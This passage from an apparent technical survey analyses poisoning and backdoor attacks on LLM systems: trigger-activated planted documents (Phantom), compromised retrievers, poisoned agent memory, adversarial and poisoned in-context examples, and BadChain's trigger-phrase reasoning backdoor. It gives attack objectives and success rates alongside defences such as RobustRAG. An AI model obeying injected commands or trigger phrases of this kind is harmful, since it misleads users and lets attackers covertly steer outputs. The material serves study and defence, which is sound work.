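PoisonedRAG works on questions that the attacker picked in advance. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) likens this to targeted poisoning and presents the counterpart of a backdoor, in which a single planted document affects any question that contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity.

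The retriever has to pick the document when the trigger is present and ignore it otherwise. Chaudhari and colleagues take *n* ordinary questions *q_j*, add the trigger *t* to each, and look for a passage *p* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ [sim(*p*, *q_j*) − sim(*p*, *q_j* + *t*)]

where sim is the retriever's similarity score. The result is low when *p* is far from the ordinary questions and close to the same questions with the trigger. The rest of the passage carries a command to the language model.

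In one test, the command was to write something hostile about Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox. Four open models did so for 80% to 96% of questions that contained the name, and never did so without the attack. In another test, the command was to refuse to answer, and the models refused 67% to 100% of the time. They already refused 7% to 57% of the same questions without the attack, so it does not account for all of the refusals. Each figure comes from 25 questions, run three times.

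Chaudhari and colleagues write that Phantom "mimics the effects" of a backdoor without tampering with training. By the definition used for models, the language model has no backdoor, because the trigger does nothing when the same model has a clean corpus. A defender who scanned its weights would find nothing wrong. The system as a whole does have a backdoor, since it behaves normally until someone types the trigger. Innocent users supply that trigger, as they do with the company file paths that set off Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

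Phantom also meets the definition of indirect prompt injection, because its document contains a command. "Corpus poisoning" describes how the attacker gets into the system, "prompt injection" describes what the document contains, and "backdoor" describes when the document takes effect.

### Compromised retrievers and poisoned memories

Tran and colleagues divide backdoors in RAG systems into those planted at test time, such as Phantom, and those planted during training. TrojanRAG, from 2024, belongs to the second group. The attacker trains the retriever so that questions containing a trigger lead to documents the attacker has supplied. The attack leaves the language model unchanged, but it is still a backdoor in the ordinary sense because it changes the weights of the retriever, which is also a trained model. It counts as data poisoning if the attacker supplied training examples and as model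 poisoning if the attacker controlled the retriever itself.

Deleting the planted documents would stop TrojanRAG's current effects, but the compromised retriever would still react to the trigger and could retrieve the next document the attacker plants. The operator has to replace the retriever as well.

Tran and colleagues also describe BALD, an attack in which the attacker fine-tunes the language model so that a trigger inside a retrieved document sets off unsafe behaviour. The document may look harmless because the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights. To remove that behaviour, the operator has to replace the language model.

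The corpus can also be an agent's own memory. Some agents save records of past tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. Xu and colleagues describe AgentPoison (2024) and the newer MINJA and MemoryGraft as attacks that plant records in this memory to influence later plans or actions. In AgentPoison, the agent retrieves the planted records only when a request contains a trigger. If the planted records are worked examples, they also act as poisoned demonstrations in the prompt.

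| Attack | What the attacker alters | Whose weights change | What the operator has to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | Documents | Nobody's | The corpus |
| Phantom | One document | Nobody's | The corpus |
| TrojanRAG | The retriever and documents | The retriever's | The retriever and the corpus |
| BALD | The language model | The language model's | The language model |
| AgentPoison | Records in memory | Nobody's | The memory |

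An agent's memory makes repair harder than the table suggests. An agent that acts on a false record may save a new record of what it did, and deleting the false record would not remove the new one. The agent is then like the mail filter that retrains every night on its own classifications, except that the agent's weights never change.

### Answering from each document separately

A language model that reads ten passages together can be misled by one of them. RobustRAG, a defence proposed by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the ten answers, so a false passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

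For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose an attacker gets one passage about the Harbour Hotel into the top ten, and the nine clean passages give seven answers of "open" and two of "closed". Whatever the planted passage contains, it can add only one vote, so the worst result is seven to three. An answer is safe if its lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of planted ones. Xiang and colleagues call such an answer certified, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

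Voting doesn't work for free-text answers, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the language model write a final answer from them. A second version combines the probabilities the model gives each possible next word.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, one PoisonedRAG passage among ten made an undefended system give the attacker's answer 76% to 80% of the time. With RobustRAG, the rate fell to 3% to 15%. In the best case, Xiang and colleagues could certify that 38% of the short answers would be correct whatever one passage contained. Without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 71% and the undefended system's was 69%.

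The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are malicious. It also would not help against the original PoisonedRAG set-up, in which planted texts made up nearly all of the five retrieved passages. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several documents. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified RobustRAG on HotpotQA, which has many such questions. At a strict setting, the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of questions correctly.

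### The resemblance to defences for training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects training data in a similar way. It divides a training set into parts, trains a separate classifier on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part from its content alone, so a poisoned example can't change where the others are placed. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one classifier.

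If *n₁* classifiers vote for the winner and *n₂* for the runner-up, then, apart from ties, the result withstands this many added or removed examples:

ρ = ⌊(*n₁* − *n₂*) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With 35 votes for "cat" and 12 for "dog", ρ is 11. The lead is halved because a poisoned classifier can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. In the hotel example, the clean votes were counted after the planted passage had taken its place, so the attacker could only add votes.

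On MNIST, at least half of the test images kept their certified classification despite more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, at least half kept theirs despite nine such changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by reusing each example in several classifiers. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), such voting protects against both triggerless poisoning and backdoors, as long as the trigger would not also work on a model trained on clean data.

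The same kind of defence can work for pixels, training examples and documents because in each case the attacker controls only a few of many pieces. Levine and Feizi adapted their method for training examples from a defence against evasion, which hides most of an image's pixels from the classifier so that a few altered pixels have limited influence. Because the defence works whether the pieces enter during training or afterwards, its use against planted documents does not show that planting them is data poisoning.

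The two defences also cannot replace each other. If the false page about the hotel has changed the language model's weights, RobustRAG still uses those weights for all ten answers, so the error can appear in every one. If a retriever gives the same false page to 50 separately trained models, partitioning the training data does not stop all 50 from repeating the error.

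## Poisoned examples in a prompt

An attacker who cannot change a language model's training data may still be able to change the examples in its prompt. These examples pair inputs with the answers the model should give, as training examples do, but the model reads them only at inference time. Researchers have variously described attacks on prompt examples as data poisoning, adversarial attacks and backdoors.

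### Learning from a prompt

Suppose an office sorts its mail with a language model, and it wants adverts from its own suppliers to count as spam. Instead of fine-tuning the model, it puts four labelled examples in front of each new message:

| Message | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The 3 pm meeting is now at 4 | legitimate |
| Weekly offers from your paper supplier | spam |
| Your invoice for March | legitimate |
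| New printers, 20% off for regular customers | spam |
| Spring sale on office chairs | ? |

The model continues the pattern and answers "spam". This is called in-context learning. The answer is F_Θ(E, x), where E is the list of examples, x is the new message and Θ is the model's weights, which don't change.

If an attacker relabels the two adverts as "legitimate", the model will probably let the chair sale through. The next prompt with correct labels gets the right answer again, because nothing in the model has changed.

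False labels are less effective when the model's training already strongly favors the right answer. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), random labels lowered the accuracy of Llama2-7B, an open model, from 88.6% to 82.1% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and from 73.1% to 43.6% at sorting tweets into four emotions. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when every label was reversed, small models gave the reversed answer for film reviews about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that on other classification tasks, models of several designs could learn reversed labels from the examples.

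### Changing the wording and keeping the labels

The most effective attacks leave the labels alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, altered only the text of the examples, by swapping words or by inserting, deleting and swapping characters. For a message x with the correct label z, their attack can be written as

minimise p_Θ(z | E′, x) over all E′ in R

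where p_Θ is the probability the model gives to the correct label and R contains the versions of the examples that stay close to the originals. As in the formula for evasion, Θ is fixed. The attacker searches over E′ and leaves x alone.

One attack on LLaMA-7B changed the examples in its prompt. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the attack made 59.39% of the model's previously correct answers wrong when the prompt held one example, and 97.72% when it held eight. More examples usually help a model, but they also give the attacker more text to change.

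This version of the attack tailors the examples to one known message. Wang and colleagues also made a reusable version by searching for changes to the examples that worked on a small set of messages at once, an idea they took from universal adversarial perturbations. The reusable version succeeded on 72.32% of DBpedia inputs the attacker had never seen.

He and colleagues assumed an attacker with even less knowledge. In their attack, ICLPoison, the user draws examples at random from a pool, and the attacker can edit entries in that pool without knowing the new message, the model or how many examples the user will draw. The attacker uses a stand-in model and looks for an edited example x′ that changes the model's internal state as much as possible:

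maximise min_l ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖

Here h_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer *l* computes at the end of a prompt containing the original example x. Dividing by the length puts all layers on the same scale, and taking the minimum forces the attack to disturb every layer.

Replacing up to five words with synonyms in each example in the prompt cut Llama2-7B's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the poisoned examples did more than deprive the model of useful information. The same edits, made using Llama2-7B, also lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5%.

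Those figures come from a fully poisoned pool. Llama2-7B lost over 7 percentage points with 10% of the pool poisoned, and about 15 with 20% poisoned. The user drew five examples each time, so the chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) at the 10% level and 67% at the 20% level.

Paraphrasing the examples with GPT-4 before use raised accuracy under the synonym attack from 18.5% to 52.1%. It worked better against a variant that appended five meaningless tokens, raising accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2%. The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) examines this kind of attack, and defences against it, for social media posts about health.

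The two groups attack the same part of the prompt in much the same way, but Wang and colleagues call theirs an adversarial attack and He and colleagues call theirs data poisoning. Surveys also classify these attacks differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) covers poisoned in-context examples but notes that they leave the weights unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by target (pre-training, several kinds of later training, or retrieval) and has no entry for in-context examples. In Vassilev and colleagues' scheme, an example that a third party planted in someone else's prompt would fit best under indirect prompt injection, as a planted document does.

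### The argument from gradient descent

The case for "data poisoning" is stronger than a resemblance between two lists of labelled examples. It runs as follows:

1. In-context examples do the work of training data, because they determine how the model treats new inputs.
2. The model learns from them in the way that training does, by gradient descent.
3. Corrupting the data that a model learns from is data poisoning.
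4. Therefore, corrupting in-context examples is data poisoning.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) supports the second premise. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Their attention layers update the representation of each piece of text by adding information from the others, weighted by relevance. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the parameters of a simplified attention layer so that it does exactly what one step of gradient descent would do.

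Take a model that predicts *y* = *wx*, with a single weight *w* that starts at 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over *N* examples, with step size η, gives

*w* = (η/*N*) Σ *y_i* *x_i*

so the prediction for a new input *x* is

*wx* = (η/*N*) Σ *y_i* (*x_i* *x*)

An attention layer can compute the right-hand side without storing *w*. The right-hand side is a sum of the examples' labels, each weighted by the product of that example's input and the new input.

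The toy mail scores can serve as data. Let *x* be a message's score minus 5, and let *y* be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The prompt contains a legitimate message that scores 2 and a spam message that scores 9, so their inputs are −3 and 4. The new message scores 7, so its input is 2. With η/*N* = 0.1:

| | Weight after one step | Prediction from the weight | Prediction from the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
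| Correct labels | 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, spam | 0.1 × (6 + 8) = 1.4, spam |
| Spam example labelled "legitimate" | 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.1 | −0.1 × 2 = −0.2, legitimate | 0.1 × (6 − 8) = −0.2, legitimate |

The false label does the same damage either way. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on problems like this one, and the learned weights matched the construction. They therefore use "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably. But they expect their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and their construction leaves out softmax, the step that normally turns relevance scores into proportions.

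### Do ordinary language models do this?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) replied that a transformer's ability to carry out gradient descent doesn't show that ordinary language models do so. The networks in the earlier experiments had trained only on series of input–output pairs, while language models train on ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices are much less sparse.

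Another reason for doubt is that language models often change their answers when someone reorders the examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on the whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues also tested two variants of gradient descent that do depend on order, and found that on LLaMA-7B both were much less sensitive to it than in-context learning.

Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same examples in the prompt and as fine-tuning data, then compared its most likely next words. The two methods changed its predictions differently. A few examples in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on the same few. On news topics, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512. The paper concludes that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis". The researchers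 could not test every part of the network where gradient descent might be happening.

The method is disputed even for simple networks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a faster method than gradient descent, one that also takes account of how the gradient changes. But the dispute matters little for the label "data poisoning", which also covers false examples added to the store of a nearest-neighbour classifier, even though that classifier doesn't use gradient descent. A defender of the label could drop the second premise and say only that the model learns from the examples somehow.

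Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as removing the prompt and slightly changing the weights of the layer after attention. Suppose that layer multiplies its input by 2. Attention passes it 3 without the examples and 4.5 with them, so the examples raise the output from 6 to 9. Removing the examples and changing the weight from 2 to 3 would also give 9.

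Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never makes this change. The change also depends on the new message as well as the examples. If a different message made attention pass on a 4 without the examples and a 5 with them, the equivalent weight would be 2.5. The result holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and even for an untrained network. If an equivalent weight change were enough for poisoning, an instruction, a retrieved document and even the opening words of a reworded spam message would all count as training data, and evasion of language models would count as poisoning.

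The argument therefore fails at its third premise, at least if "data poisoning" means interference with training. Poisoned examples in a prompt work on a model with frozen weights, and their direct effect ends when the prompt does. The short duration alone does not rule out poisoning, since the attack on test-time adaptation counted as poisoning even when its effect lasted only one batch. But that attack changed statistics that training normally sets, while in-context examples change only temporary values that the model recomputes for every input.

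### A backdoor in the prompt and a backdoor in the weights

Attackers can also use examples to teach a model how to respond to a trigger. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked chain-of-thought prompts, in which each example shows the reasoning that leads to the answer. In some of the examples, they added a phrase such as "in arcane parlance" to the question, inserted an extra reasoning step that multiplied the result by 2.1, and gave the resulting wrong answer. When the same phrase appeared in a new question, the model usually added the extra step.

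Averaged over six sets of reasoning problems, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 76.6% on Llama2, the least susceptible of the four models. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the intended kind of response and included the extra reasoning step. Models gave the exact wrong answer the attacker intended less often, because that also required solving the original problem correctly. Without the extra reasoning step, the attack never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time.

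Xiang and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were more susceptible, but that may not hold for newer models. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) cites reports that models that spend more computation on reasoning are better at resisting malicious instructions in prompts, though those reports were not about poisoned examples.

A BadChain attacker needs access to the user's prompt, which a dishonest prompt-writing service would have, but not to the model. The attack leaves the training data and weights unchanged, so defences that clean or repair them don't stop it. Shuffling all the words in the examples' reasoning cut the attack's success rate on one set of school maths problems from 97.0% to 0.4%, but it also cut GPT-4's accuracy on clean prompts from 91.2% to 53.5%. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024)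 describes another attack that puts triggers in the examples without fine-tuning.

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) puts the backdoor in the weights instead. The attacker is a model supplier who doesn't know how customers will write their prompts. The supplier fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples of one task, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. Even when a customer puts clean examples in the prompt, the model gives the supplier's chosen label if the trigger word appears.

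The researchers fine-tuned models with a single prompt format for judging film reviews and then tried 12 others. In a model with 6 billion weights, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with every one. Prompts that gave higher accuracy on clean reviews also tended to make the backdoor more reliable, so a customer who looks for the best prompt is likely to strengthen the backdoor by accident. The backdoor also made the same model worse at translating German into English, lowering its score on BLEU, a standard scale, from 28.5 to 11.8.

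Fine-tuning on ordinary text for 500 steps removed this backdoor. A customer without access to the weights could only weaken it, by adding the trigger to the examples in the prompt while keeping their correct labels. This defense requires knowing the trigger, and it was less effective with larger models.

The four questions separate these attacks:

| | ICLPoison | BadChain | Kandpal and colleagues |
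| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When does the attacker act? | Inference time | Inference time | Training time |
| What does the attacker alter? | Examples for the prompt | Examples in the prompt, and the question | The model's weights |
| Do the weights change? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the input carry a trigger? | No | Yes | Yes |

The attack by Kandpal and colleagues, like TrojanNN, plants a backdoor by poisoning the model. BadChain instead attacks the model's inputs. Its backdoor, like Phantom's, belongs to the whole system, here the model and prompt together, and replacing the examples in the prompt removes it.

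### When someone stores the examples

An office that writes new examples for every message limits the damage from a false example. Most applications, though, would store and reuse their examples. If the office's software supplier puts the same file of four examples in front of every customer's mail, an attacker who relabels the adverts in it once can affect all the customers until somebody corrects the file.

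Reuse makes the attack more like data poisoning, because the attacker can act weeks before the message arrives and doesn't need to see it, as in ICLPoison and the reusable attack by Wang and colleagues. But correcting the file is enough to restore the right answers, as it is with a planted document in a retrieval corpus, because the attack doesn't change the model's weights.

If the supplier later fine-tunes a model on the stored examples, the attack on that model is data poisoning, even though the attacker made only one edit and may have intended only to change the prompt. The false labels can alter the new model's weights, and correcting the file afterwards will not repair the model.

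An edit that works in a prompt may not work in training. The synonyms in ICLPoison are meant to disturb the internal state of a model with fixed weights, and fine-tuning could make a model less sensitive to them. The examples in BadChain seem more likely to work in training because they pair a trigger with a consistent extra step. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks* describes a similar attack through fine-tuning, in which training examples with a trigger word teach the model a false shortcut in its reasoning. Another version has no added trigger word and spreads the false reasoning over several examples, each with a correct final answer. Models sometimes corrected the false reasoning before they answered, which made the attack less reliable.

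The supplier could also fine-tune on the assistant's past answers instead of the stored examples. Any adverts that the assistant had let through because of the false labels would then become training data, as happens with the mail filter that retrains on its own classifications.
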